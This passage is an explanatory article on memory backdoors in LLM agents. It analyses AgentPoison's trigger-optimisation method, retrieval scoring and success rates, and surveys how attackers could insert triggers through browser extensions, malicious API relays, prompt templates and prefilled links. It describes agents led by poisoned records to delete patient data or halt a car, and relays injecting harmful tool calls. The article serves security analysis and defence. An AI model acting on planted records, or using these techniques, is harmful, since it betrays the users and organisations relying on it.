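# What an attacker must control to activate a backdoor planted in an LLM agent's memory

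## What is a memory backdoor, and why is planting it not enough?

A memory backdoor is a record that an attacker places in an LLM agent's long-term memory to make the agent misbehave when a particular word, phrase or topic, called the trigger, comes up. An LLM agent is a large language model that plans and acts through tools on a user's behalf, doing tasks such as searching the web, sending email, running code or updating a patient's file. Until the trigger comes up, the agent works as its users expect.

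A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says agents need memory because this window is far too small to hold what has happened and what the agent has learned from it. Developers therefore add an external memory, a store outside the model from which the agent fetches records when it needs them. Another survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), distinguishes this store from the knowledge frozen in the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. It also distinguishes the whole store from the few records that reach the model at any one step. A poisoned record, meaning one placed in memory to change the agent's later behaviour, therefore has no effect unless it reaches the model.

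### How an agent finds a record

In the simplest design each record is a pair. The key is a past request and the value is the solution that the agent found for it. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose AgentPoison attack is the standard example of a memory backdoor, describe how an agent picks among such pairs. An embedder, a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), converts every key, and it does so in such a way that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a new request arrives, the same embedder converts that too. The agent then scores each key against the request by cosine similarity:

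$$\mathrm{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ is the embedder, $k$ is a key, and $q$ is the retrieval query, the exact text that the agent compares with its memory. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between them. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The agent puts the K highest-scoring records into the model's context beside the request, and the model chooses its next action based on both. The developer sets K. Some designs also adjust the score. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) multiplies each record's score by a weight between 0 and 1 for the record's importance, whereas conventional systems in effect set every weight to 1.

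In this design, a record is retrieved if it scores higher than enough of the other records, with no fixed score to reach. Its chances therefore depend on what else the memory holds as well as on the query.

The retrieval query may also differ from what the user typed. *From Storage to Experience* treats retrieval as a function of whatever the agent currently observes, and in *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) it can also depend on the agent's plan. An agent that opens a web page and then consults its memory may therefore search with words that no user wrote. It may also skip the lookup, since retrieval is optional at each step in the scheme of *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025).

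### Harm on cue, and normal behaviour otherwise

Chen and colleagues define the backdoor by two goals. Let $q$ be a request drawn at random from those that users ordinarily make, $q\oplus\tau$ the same request with the trigger $\tau$ inserted, and $D$ the memory after poisoning. Let $R_K$ stand for the K records that the agent retrieves, $a_m$ for the malicious action and $a_b$ for the proper one. The attacker wants to make both of these probabilities as high as possible:

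$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus\tau,\;R_K(q\oplus\tau,D))=a_m\big]$$

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{LLM}(q,\;R_K(q,D))=a_b\big]$$

The second goal keeps the backdoor hidden, because people notice an agent that fails at everything. In *MemPoison*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA, an earlier attack that plants records through conversation, on a personal assistant with plain storage. The assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 46%. They attribute the drop to the poisoned records lying so close to benign ones in the vector space that harmless questions retrieved the poisoned records too.

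The first goal assumes that the trigger is already in the query. The formula gives the chance of harm over requests to which somebody has added $\tau$, but it doesn't specify who added it or how.

Planting is also not enough for an older kind of backdoor, which sits in the model's weights. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual backdoor attack as one that embeds a malicious exploit during training, which a trigger then invokes at test time. A memory backdoor doesn't change the weights, so it may well survive if the operator replaces the model but keeps the memory. Deleting the record should remove it, though *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns that summaries, indices and shared copies can outlive the entry they came from. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that, among attacks on predictive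 AI such as classifiers, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. Similarly, if users would not supply the trigger themselves, an attacker using a memory backdoor needs control of both the memory and the agent's later input.

In a prompt injection, by contrast, the model follows the attacker's text as soon as it reads it. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. The attack needs no memory and can be over within a single session. With a memory backdoor, weeks may pass between the planting and the harm, and Lin and colleagues point out that a detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot cover both. An attacker can also combine the two techniques, using text hidden in a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection) to get the poisoned record written and,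 later, to deliver the trigger.

### A retrieval example

In a hypothetical example, an office agent has two records about invoices and retrieves only the best match for a request (K = 1). The benign record describes how the agent checked an earlier invoice against the order before paying. The poisoned record has the trigger in its key, and its value describes a payment made without that check. A user asks the agent to deal with a new invoice.

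| Retrieval query | Benign record | Poisoned record | Agent retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request without the trigger | 0.80 | 0.35 | benign record |
| Same request with the trigger | 0.45 | 0.92 | poisoned record |

Only the query differs between the two rows; the poisoned record is the same. Inserting the trigger moves the query's vector away from ordinary invoice requests and towards the poisoned key, which lowers the benign record's score and raises the poisoned record's. The angle between the query and the poisoned record falls from about 70 degrees to about 23. A weaker trigger that raised the poisoned record's score to 0.75 but left the benign one at 0.80 would fail here, because the benign record would still score higher.

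With a larger K, the agent might fetch both records, and the model would then receive two conflicting precedents. Published retrieval rates depend on how researchers treat this case. Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record is poisoned. Wang and colleagues check whether the poisoned record is among the top K and, in their main results, whether it ranks first.

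Wang and colleagues also tested a setup close to the one in the first row on working systems. They built a personal, a medical and a financial agent, gave each 2,000 benign records, and planted a malicious record without a trigger. They tested plain storage and three memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) that use a language model to extract and rewrite what they keep. The record got into memory in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it never ranked first in retrieval, and the agents never acted on it.

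This is the clearest evidence that planting is not enough, but it applies only to records unrelated to the queries. A record written to resemble common requests could be retrieved without a special trigger, and Lin and colleagues list one attack, MemoryGraft, as trigger-free for roughly that reason.

### Four conditions for harm

For a triggered backdoor to do damage, four things have to happen in order:

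1. The poisoned record enters memory.
2. The trigger reaches the retrieval query.
3. The agent retrieves the record.
4. The agent acts on it.

The record must still work after it is stored, which is hard to ensure when the memory system edits its contents. Wang and colleagues found three ways this can fail. The system may drop the trigger as noise, store the trigger separately from the harmful content (the payload), or reword the trigger until it no longer matches. When they simply joined a trigger to its payload and passed the result through LangMem, it entered memory in 59% to 74% of attempts, but the agents never retrieved the payload as the top result.

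The trigger can reach the retrieval query by several routes. The attacker may type it, the front end (the software between the user and the agent) may add it, somebody may persuade the user to include it, or the agent may pick it up from a page or message it reads. The trigger may also be natural, meaning that users supply it in ordinary use without the attacker's help. These routes require very different things from an attacker, and an experimenter who inserts the trigger by hand has not tested any of them.

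Retrieval depends on the scores, as in the invoice example, but whether the agent acts on what it retrieves depends on the model and the task, since a model can read a bad precedent and ignore it. Feng and colleagues ran AgentPoison with the trigger supplied and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 87% of triggered coding runs and in none of the triggered web runs. Their figure does not show how much of that gap arose at retrieval rather than at the decision to act.

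Write $W$, $T$, $R$ and $A$ for the four events. The chance of harm from one attempt at planting and one later query is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(W)\cdot P(T\mid W)\cdot P(R\mid W,T)\cdot P(A\mid W,T,R)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Each rate is conditional on the steps before it: the third, for instance, is the chance of retrieval once the record is in memory and the trigger is in the query. Take invented rates of 0.9 for writing, 0.8 for retrieval and 0.6 for action, and leave the trigger's rate as $p$:

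$$0.9\times p\times 0.8\times 0.6=0.432\,p$$

If every query contains the trigger, $p$ is 1 and the attack succeeds 43% of the time. If one query in a thousand contains it, $p$ is 0.001 and the success rate drops to 0.04%, even though the record, embedder and model are the same. A test in which the experimenters supply the trigger would give 43% in both cases.

The 0.04% is a rate per query, however, and a record can stay in memory for many queries. Suppose that the record, if written, stays in place for 1,000 queries, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the trigger. The chance of at least one harmful action is then about 34%, so a rare trigger can still be dangerous in a busy system. Waiting does not help an attacker whose trigger is a string that nobody would ever type, because $p$ stays practically zero.

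Readers need to know which published success rates are conditional before comparing or multiplying them. A conditional rate assumes that an earlier step has succeeded, so it can be much higher than the rate for the whole attack. For the InjecMEM attack, Lin and colleagues report a 76.6% success rate once the agent has retrieved the poisoned record, but 35.6% for retrieval and success together. If both rates come from the same trials, the agent retrieved the record a little under half the time.

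The opposite mistake is to multiply rates that already account for earlier failures. Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to a personal agent with A-Mem. The poisoned record entered memory in 87% of attempts, ranked first in retrieval for 54% of triggered queries and determined the answer for 31% of triggered queries. The agent therefore acted on about 57% of the retrievals, and the 31% already accounts for failed retrieval. It doesn't account for queries without the trigger, so a success rate across all queries would have to include how often the trigger appears.

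### Access to write, access at query time, and knowledge

An attacker's requirements fall into three kinds. Write access is any ability to get a record into the store, whether by editing it directly or by causing the agent to write it. Access at query time is any means of getting the trigger into the retrieval query. Knowledge of the system includes which embedder the agent uses and how its memory rewrites text. Write access determines whether $W$ can happen at all, and access at query time determines $p$. Knowledge mostly improves the other probabilities. An attacker who knows the embedder exactly can design a trigger that retrieves the planted record almost every time it appears in a query, but this doesn't make another user more likely to type the trigger.

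An attacker can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, someone who can edit a public wiki can write to the memory of any agent that stores the wiki's content there. They may well also know which embedder the agent uses, since many systems use open-source ones, but they cannot control the questions other people ask the agent.

NIST's general taxonomy separates an attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge. Capabilities for attacks on generative AI include query access, the ability to submit one's own queries, and resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the system will read. Knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (little or none). Work on agents is less consistent. Feng and colleagues compare seven attacks in a table whose "Access" column is filled with "white-box" and "black-box". In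 NIST's usage, those terms describe what the attacker knows, so they don't indicate who puts the trigger in the query.

Lin and colleagues do better by listing the attacker's access and the activation condition in separate columns. They list MINJA's access as "query-only", meaning that the attacker plants the poisoned record by using the agent as an ordinary user would, and cannot edit its memory or anyone else's queries. To activate the backdoor, the victim must ask about a particular term, which causes the agent to retrieve the record.

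## What does the AgentPoison experiment assume about the user's query?

AgentPoison assumes that the user's query already contains the trigger and never explains how it gets there. It is much more specific about the memory, to which the attacker has partial access. In practice, this means adding a small number of records. The paper defines the poisoned memory as the clean memory plus the attacker's records, so existing records don't change. The key of each added record is an ordinary request with the trigger inserted, and its value is a solution that leads the agent towards the malicious action.

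*AgentPoison* gives two cases in which an attacker might have access to the agent's memory. An outside company may host the memory, or the agent may rely on an unverified knowledge base such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can edit a page. The Wikipedia case fits only one of the three agents attacked in the experiment, the one that answers questions from about 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The other two retrieve past driving situations and past database tasks, so an attacker would need access to the host or to the agent's own history. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) dismisses such attacks as impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the memory store or the agent itself, and therefore needs the user's credentials. That objection seems fair for an agent with a private memory, but too strong for one that reads a public wiki.

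AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the embedder. The paper cites earlier backdoor attacks, including the prompt-based BadChain, as precedent for its assumptions. MINJA, a later attack, does not require any control over other users' queries.

### The trigger in the formula and the tests

The formula for the attacker's first goal covers only requests of the form $q\oplus\tau$, which already contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe $\oplus$ as injecting the trigger into the query, and they add in a footnote that the trigger can go anywhere in the text. They don't say who injects it.

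The AgentPoison experiments use only the two extreme values of $p$, the share of queries that contain the trigger. In the instructions with their code, Chen and colleagues tell the tester to paste the trigger into the agent's script and run each experiment twice. The run with the trigger ($p=1$) gives the attack success rates, and the run without it ($p=0$) gives the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests. The tester sets $p$ in both runs, so it doesn't depend on what a user or an attacker does.

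AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024, does not explain in its main text or appendices how the trigger would get into a user's query. The only requirement mentioned in its limitations paragraph is white-box access to the embedder.

The paper's illustrations come closest to explaining how the trigger gets into the query, but they suggest different answers. In the overview diagram, a passenger asks the car for a lift to the airport and adds a short remark about driving safely, which is the trigger. This looks like something a passenger might type. In the appendix's worked example, however, the trigger comes at the end of a machine-written description of the car's speed and the objects around it. Chen and colleagues label this text a user instruction, but passengers don't write it. To put a trigger there, an attacker would have to control the software that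 writes the description, or some input that the software copies into it.

### How the trigger finds its record

A program finds the trigger by starting from a phrase related to the agent's task and repeatedly replacing single tokens (words or pieces of words). It selects replacements for how they move the vectors of triggered requests, not for their meaning. It uses the embedder's internals to predict which replacements are promising.

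Two quantities define a useful direction. The first is the uniqueness loss, which pushes triggered requests away from ordinary ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{uni}}(\tau)=-\frac{1}{N\,|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus\tau)-c_n\rVert$$

$Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, and $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that the benign keys form in the vector space. The double sum measures the average distance between the triggered requests and those centres. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss increases this distance.

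The compactness loss pulls triggered requests towards each other:

$$L_{\mathrm{cpt}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus\tau)-\bar E(\tau)\rVert$$

Here $\bar E(\tau)$ is the average vector of all the triggered requests, so the loss is small when their vectors are close together, whatever the requests are about. The program minimises $L_{\mathrm{uni}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{cpt}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. It also favours triggers that keep the request readable and make the model likely to take the malicious action.

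A few poisoned records are enough because their keys also contain the trigger, so they land in the same small cluster as the triggered requests. The benign records lie far away, so almost none of them outrank the poisoned ones in retrieval. An attacker without such a trigger would need poisoned records near every kind of request that users make. Chen and colleagues found that an earlier attack on retrieval systems, Corpus Poisoning Attack, needed many more poisoned records for roughly this reason.

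AgentPoison also reports results with each loss removed in turn, using GPT-3.5. Without the uniqueness loss, retrieval success fell from 80% to 57% on the driving agent and from 66% to 26% on the question-answering agent. Removing the compactness loss reduced it less, to 63% and 39%.

The program adds the trigger to each request in the sample $Q$, so the optimisation cannot measure whether a user would ever add it.

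### The three agents

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents. They tried to make Agent-Driver, which plans a car's movements, stop the car suddenly. They tried to get a wrong or unhelpful answer from a question-answering agent that uses the ReAct method, in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. They also tried to make EHRAgent, which writes database code to work with patients' records, delete a patient's data.

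| Agent | Records in memory | Poisoned records | Poisoned share | Tokens in trigger | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 6 | 250 |
| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 | 229 |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 2 | 100 |

The abstract gives a poison rate below 0.1%, but the health-record agent's memory had two poisoned records in 700, or about 0.29%. This agent normally starts with only four records. Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory because almost every attack they tried worked well against one that small.

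The actions in the poisoned driving records are correct, so someone checking the records for bad driving advice would find none. Chen and colleagues took real situations in which the car was right to stop and added the trigger to the description, so that the model would associate the trigger with stopping. For the other two agents, they replaced the correct output with a malicious one.

AgentPoison tests each of three agents with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3, and with two embedders, for a total of twelve combinations. One embedder is trained together with the language model (end-to-end training). The other is trained separately to place related texts close together and unrelated texts far apart (contrastive training).

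### What the success rates measure

Chen and colleagues report three attack success rates, abbreviated ASR:

- ASR-r, for retrieval, is the share of test requests for which every retrieved record is poisoned.
- ASR-a, for action, is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action, such as a plan to stop suddenly.
- ASR-t, the end-to-end rate, is the share of all test requests that end in the intended effect. For the driving agent, this means that the planned path strays too far from the correct one over the next three seconds.

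The retrieval measure is strict because some agents filter what they retrieve. The driving agent, for instance, has a language model choose the most relevant of the records it retrieves, so one benign record among them could prevent the attack.

Across the twelve combinations, the averages are 81% for ASR-r, 59% for ASR-a and 63% for ASR-t. Averaging the four combinations for each agent gives a less even picture:

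| Agent | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81% | 80% | 58% |
| Question answering | 64% | 43% | 69% |
| Health records | 98% | 55% | 62% |

Multiplying all three rates would count the earlier failures twice, since ASR-t already includes them. Even ASR-r times ASR-a gives 48%, below the 63% ASR-t that Chen and colleagues measured. The gap is largest for the health-record agent with LLaMA 3 and the end-to-end embedder. Its ASR-r was 96.7% and its ASR-a was 7.7%, which multiply to about 7%, but its ASR-t was 68.9%.

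One likely reason is that ASR-r counts a request that retrieves a mixture of poisoned and benign records as a failure, even though it may still end in harm. Another is that the agent may produce the effect without the target action. On the health-record agent, the target action is a reasoning step about deleting a patient's data, and the effect is a delete command in the code. The model could write the command without that step.

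Ordinary mistakes may also inflate ASR-t. For the question-answering agent, the intended effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and with LLaMA 3 this agent got only about half its questions right even before the attack. Chen and colleagues tried BadChain's trigger on it for comparison, using the end-to-end embedder. Retrieval succeeded for 1.2% of requests and the target action never followed, but ASR-t was still 45%. Most of that 45% must have some cause other than a full set of poisoned records. Chen and colleagues report no ASR-t for the unattacked agents, so the question-answering figures can't be corrected for ordinary mistakes, and ASR-t probably overestimates the backdoor's effect on that agent.

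The AgentPoison abstract gives an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent. The introduction gives 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end, so the abstract's figure can only refer to retrieval. Even for retrieval, it doesn't hold for every agent, because the question-answering agent averages 64%. Readers who take 80% as the chance of a crash or a deleted record will overestimate that chance, even with the trigger present.

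The loss of accuracy on ordinary requests was small. Chen and colleagues report an average loss of 0.74 percentage points, which matches their results if every gain is counted as zero. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of about 3, and much of that variation is probably noise because the test sets were so small.

*AgentPoison* (2024) also tests the attack with fewer resources. Retrieval succeeded 62% of the time on average with a single poisoned record and a four-token trigger, and 79% of the time with a one-token trigger and 32 poisoned records. The project page combines these results into a success rate of at least 60% for one record and one token together, although the two were tested separately. If retrieval counts as successful only when every retrieved record is poisoned, then the agent in the single-record test must have retrieved just one record per request,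 or that test used a looser count.

All of these figures date from 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old. The choice of model clearly affects the results. On the health-record agent, ASR-a was above 90% with GPT-3.5 and below 22% with LLaMA 3, although retrieval was nearly perfect with both. Later tests by Feng and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that the 63% won't carry over to other systems, since the attack worked in most coding runs but in no web runs.

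### Unknown embedders and altered triggers

Because an attacker may not know which embedder the agent uses, Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on one embedder and tested them on others, including OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is available to outsiders only through an API. The triggers generally still worked, and they transferred best between embedders with the same kind of training. Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar training data, which makes a phrase that is far from ordinary requests in one embedder likely to be far from them in another. The requirement for white-box access is therefore much less restrictive than it looks, because the attacker can optimise triggers on an open-source embedder.

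AgentPoison then altered the trigger in the request but left the poisoned records unchanged. GPT-3.5 inserted three random letters or a word into the trigger, or rephrased it without changing its meaning. Separate tests added defences. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, and a rephrasing defence rewrites the whole request before the agent uses it. Each cell below gives ASR-r followed by ASR-t, in per cent.

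| Test | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger, no defence | 80.0 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 58.3 |
| Three letters inserted | 46.9 / 45.0 | 84.9 / 57.0 | 90.3 / 53.8 |
| One word inserted | 78.4 / 52.5 | 92.9 / 62.4 | 93.0 / 57.2 |
| Trigger rephrased | 66.0 / 49.7 | 88.0 / 58.1 | 85.1 / 50.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 72.3 / 47.2 | 59.6 / 61.2 | 74.5 / 59.6 |
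| Whole request rephrased | 78.4 / 50.0 | 94.4 / 62.0 | 34.0 / 17.0 |

Chen and colleagues don't say which model and embedder they used in the altered and defended runs, so the top row, from GPT-3.5 with a contrastive embedder, is only a probable baseline. On the driving and health-record agents, the trigger survived most alterations, though random letters did the most harm to the driving trigger. Oddly, on the question-answering agent, damaging the trigger seems to have raised retrieval from 66% to as much as 93%, while no combination of model and embedder in the main experiment reached even 67%. Something else must have differed between the runs, and until someone explains it, these results are weak evidence that the trigger is robust.

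The perplexity filter did little to stop the attack, and it made the agent much less accurate on ordinary requests. For the driving agent, that accuracy fell from about 91% to 74%, a larger drop than the one in ASR-t. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that triggered requests have similar perplexity to normal ones, at least for driving.

For the health-record agent, by contrast, rephrasing the whole request reduced retrieval from 99% to 34% and ASR-t from 58% to 17%, while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at about 75%. Chen and colleagues omit these results from the defence table in their main text and report them only in an appendix. Their conclusion that the attack is resilient to both defences therefore rests on the other two agents.

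The health-record trigger is two words unrelated to medicine, so a model rewriting a clinician's request would probably drop them. When GPT-3.5 rephrased only the trigger, it had to replace it with something that meant the same, and retrieval stayed at 85%. This suggests that rewriting the whole request worked as a defence because it removed the trigger, though Chen and colleagues don't report how often the rewritten requests still contained it.

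### Who would type these triggers?

A clinician is unlikely to type the same two words, just as a rewriting model is unlikely to keep them, which is a problem for an attacker who has to rely on the user to supply the trigger. The question-answering trigger is a string of unrelated names and words that is just as unlikely to appear in a real question. For these two agents, the experiment demonstrates a powerful attack only if the attacker has another way to get the trigger into the query.

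The driving trigger is less clear-cut. It reads almost like a request to be careful, though a fluent speaker wouldn't phrase it that way, and the rephrased version still had a 66% retrieval rate. A passenger might conceivably say something close enough to activate the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, which would have required collecting what passengers actually say to such a car and counting how often those unaltered requests retrieved the poisoned records.

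## Can the attacker write or alter the query?

An attacker can get the trigger into the query by changing the text on its way to the agent, typing the trigger from their own account, or leading the user to submit it. Security researchers have shown that browser extensions and links can insert text into other people's prompts, but their demonstrations stole data without activating or needing a record planted in memory.

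### BadChain's case for access to the prompt

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which AgentPoison cites as precedent, does explain how an attacker might reach the prompt. It attacks chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples and the model imitates their step-by-step reasoning. In some of the examples, the attack adds a trigger to the question and an extra step to the reasoning. For arithmetic problems, this step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When the user's question also contained the trigger, the model tended to add the same step. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4, averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, and 77% on Llama 2, the most resistant of the four models.

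Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and change the user's prompt, which they call the standard assumption in earlier backdoor attacks on language models. They say this might hold if the user hires a malicious prompt-engineering service, such as a freelancer who sells prompts online, or if an attacker intercepts the prompt by compromising the chatbot or another tool that formats the user's input (a man-in-the-middle attack).

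These situations fit BadChain better than they fit a memory backdoor. In BadChain, the examples and the question are in the same prompt, so whoever controls the prompt controls both. In AgentPoison, the examples are in the agent's memory and the question comes from the user, so the attacker would need access to the memory as well as one of these positions.

The prompt-engineering service also gives an attacker limited control over queries. A freelancer who delivers a fixed template can't alter it afterward. If the template contains the trigger, so does every query made with it, and the agent misbehaves every time, so the attack doesn't stay hidden. This might still suit an attacker who sells a template for one narrow task and wants only that task to go wrong. To add the trigger only to selected queries, an attacker needs code that runs when the user sends them.

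Later work is divided on the assumption that the attacker can alter the query. The backdoor in *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) is trained into an agent's weights. Most of its triggers come from the agent's surroundings, but the attacker still inserts the first one, a rare phrase, into the user's instruction. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that leaves the user's query unchanged as stealthier and more practical. The strongest criticism comes from the MINJA paper, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which counts the ability to insert triggers into other users' queries among the privileges that attackers often lack. Zhen Xiang, who co-wrote the MINJA paper, had made the assumption himself as a co-author of BadChain and AgentPoison.

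### What each position in the path allows

A user's words may pass through several pieces of software before and after the agent searches its memory. Only a change made before a search can affect what that search retrieves.

| Position | What it can read | What it can change | Can it get a trigger into the memory search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The prompt box and the answers on the page | Both, and it can submit prompts of its own | Yes |
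| Prompt template (fixed text) | Nothing | The words around the user's request | Yes, if the agent searches with the completed template |
| Chat app | Everything the user sends and sees | The same | Yes |
| Relay between agent and model | The model's full input, including retrieved records, and its response | The same | Only through a later search |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt templates as part of the agent's supply chain, along with model files and code packages, and treats each as a possible point of attack. A malicious code package can do more than a malicious template because it runs inside the agent and may be able to reach the memory directly.

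Many developers send their agent's requests through a relay, an intermediary that offers models from several providers behind one interface. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) calls it an LLM API router. The router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the response and all tool inputs and outputs as readable text. The agent cannot tell whether the response it receives is the one the provider sent.

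In the simplest memory design, however, the agent searches its memory before it contacts the model, so a trigger added by the relay reaches the model too late to change which records the agent retrieved. The relay could still add the trigger to a later search if the model chooses the search terms, because those terms come back through the relay. It could also do this if the agent sends text through the relay to an outside embedder. Both arrangements are plausible, but an attacker in this position needs one of them to activate a memory backdoor.

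### Extensions and relays in practice

LayerX, which sells browser security, demonstrated an attack from a browser extension. Eshed's *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack* described it on the company's blog on 31 July 2025. A chatbot's prompt box is part of a web page, so an extension that can run scripts in the page can read and write to the box. According to LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the test extension needed no special permissions.

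In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension received a question from a remote server, opened a background tab and submitted it to ChatGPT. It then sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat so the user wouldn't see it. A second demonstration targeted Gemini's side panel in Google Workspace, which can reach the user's emails, documents and contacts. Both extensions requested the data directly. An extension with this access could instead add a trigger to whatever the user was typing, but LayerX didn't test this.

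LayerX, which has a product to sell, also reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension installed and 53% have more than ten. These figures show how many people an attacker could reach through extensions, but not how many extensions are malicious.

There is evidence of actual attacks by relays. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid relays, bought from online shops, and 400 free ones. Nine of the 428, about 2%, injected malicious code into the traffic. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two used their own triggers to evade detection.

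A user who picks an honest relay may still be at risk. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that malicious versions of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source relay, appeared on Python's public package index in March 2026 and harvested credentials. Liu and colleagues also ran weakly configured decoy relays, which exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. They found 401 sessions already running in a mode where the agent acts without asking for approval.

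Fu and colleagues tested 400 malicious injections on four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) to measure what a hostile relay can make an agent do. The crudest method replaced the model's response with a harmful tool call, which is a request for the agent to run a command or change a file. The subtlest regenerated the whole response so that the harmful call blended in with the rest. Without added protection, all four agents were vulnerable to every method. A whitelist of actions and a review by another language model both helped, but neither fully prevented the attack.

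These relays changed the model's responses, while BadChain's man in the middle changes the user's prompt. Changing the response is the better choice for an attacker who controls a relay, because the altered text goes straight to the agent and doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a changed prompt. The relay cases therefore support BadChain's claim that attackers can occupy the path, but they give no reason to think those attackers would use a memory backdoor.

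### When the attacker types the trigger

An attacker with an account can type the trigger, which Wang and colleagues list as one way to activate MemPoison. The trigger's rate $p$ is then 1 for the attacker's own queries, and the attacker doesn't need to intercept anything. Whether anyone else is harmed depends on whose data and permissions the agent uses to answer.

If each user has a separate memory and the agent acts only with the permissions of the person asking, the attacker's query searches the attacker's own memory and the agent works on the attacker's own files. Unless the agent's actions reach other people, the attack affects only the attacker.

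Shared memory matters a great deal when the attacker wants a victim's query to retrieve the planted record, which is why Dong and colleagues assume it. An attacker who both plants the record and types the trigger can do both in a private memory. To harm others, this attacker needs an agent that has permissions the attacker lacks or takes actions that affect other people, whether or not the memory is shared.

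The first possibility arises when an agent uses its own account to serve everybody. An office assistant might be able to open payroll files that most staff cannot. If a junior employee gets it to send them those files, the assistant is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone with less. The assistant might refuse a direct request because it checks who is asking, but a poisoned record might still succeed if the assistant gives more weight to its own past solutions than to the request. The record could, for example, describe an earlier case in which a manager approved the same transfer. This advantage over a direct instruction depends on a design flaw, because the record makes no difference if the software checks the requester's rights before each action.

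Wang and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude Tag as an example of a shared assistant. In the Slack messaging service, a single Claude Tag agent serves everyone in a channel and builds up a lasting memory of the channel. This example shows that products with shared memory exist, but it doesn't establish whose permissions the agent uses when it opens a file. An agent could keep one memory for a channel and still apply each member's rights separately.

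In the second case, the attacker's own permissions are enough because the attack harms other people. For example, a staff member with a login to AgentPoison's health-record agent could type the trigger and delete a patient's data. The same person might be allowed to request the deletion openly, but the request log would then contain an order to delete. The triggered request would look like an ordinary question with two odd words in it. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker some deniability, as long as investigators check only the requests and not the memory or the commands the agent ran.

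For agents with isolated memories, Dong and colleagues suggest that the attacker could hijack another user's account, which they consider far more feasible than gaining a developer's access. Wang and colleagues also mention compromised accounts in shared workspaces. A hijacked account gives the attacker access to the victim's memory, data and permissions, and lets them type any instruction, with or without the trigger.

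### When the user submits the trigger

By persuading the user to submit the query, the attacker gets the same benefits as hijacking the account without needing a password, because the query runs in the victim's own session. The victim might paste a prompt from a website, follow the wording suggested in a phishing message, or click a link that opens an AI assistant with the prompt already filled in. For a memory backdoor, the prompt would only have to contain the trigger, perhaps within an otherwise useful request.

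Links that fill in an assistant's prompt are already common, and companies use them to influence its memory. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompts contained instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and free tools had made the buttons easy to create. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate, and said only that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

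These links are meant to get a record into memory, which is the first condition for harm. A second link could later supply a trigger in the same way, but the companies did not need a trigger because they wanted the assistant to recommend them whenever a customer asked a relevant question. Microsoft also warns about pasted prompts that contain commands to alter memory, which are another way to plant a record.

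Varonis, a data-security company, has found three attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants in which a link supplied the prompt:

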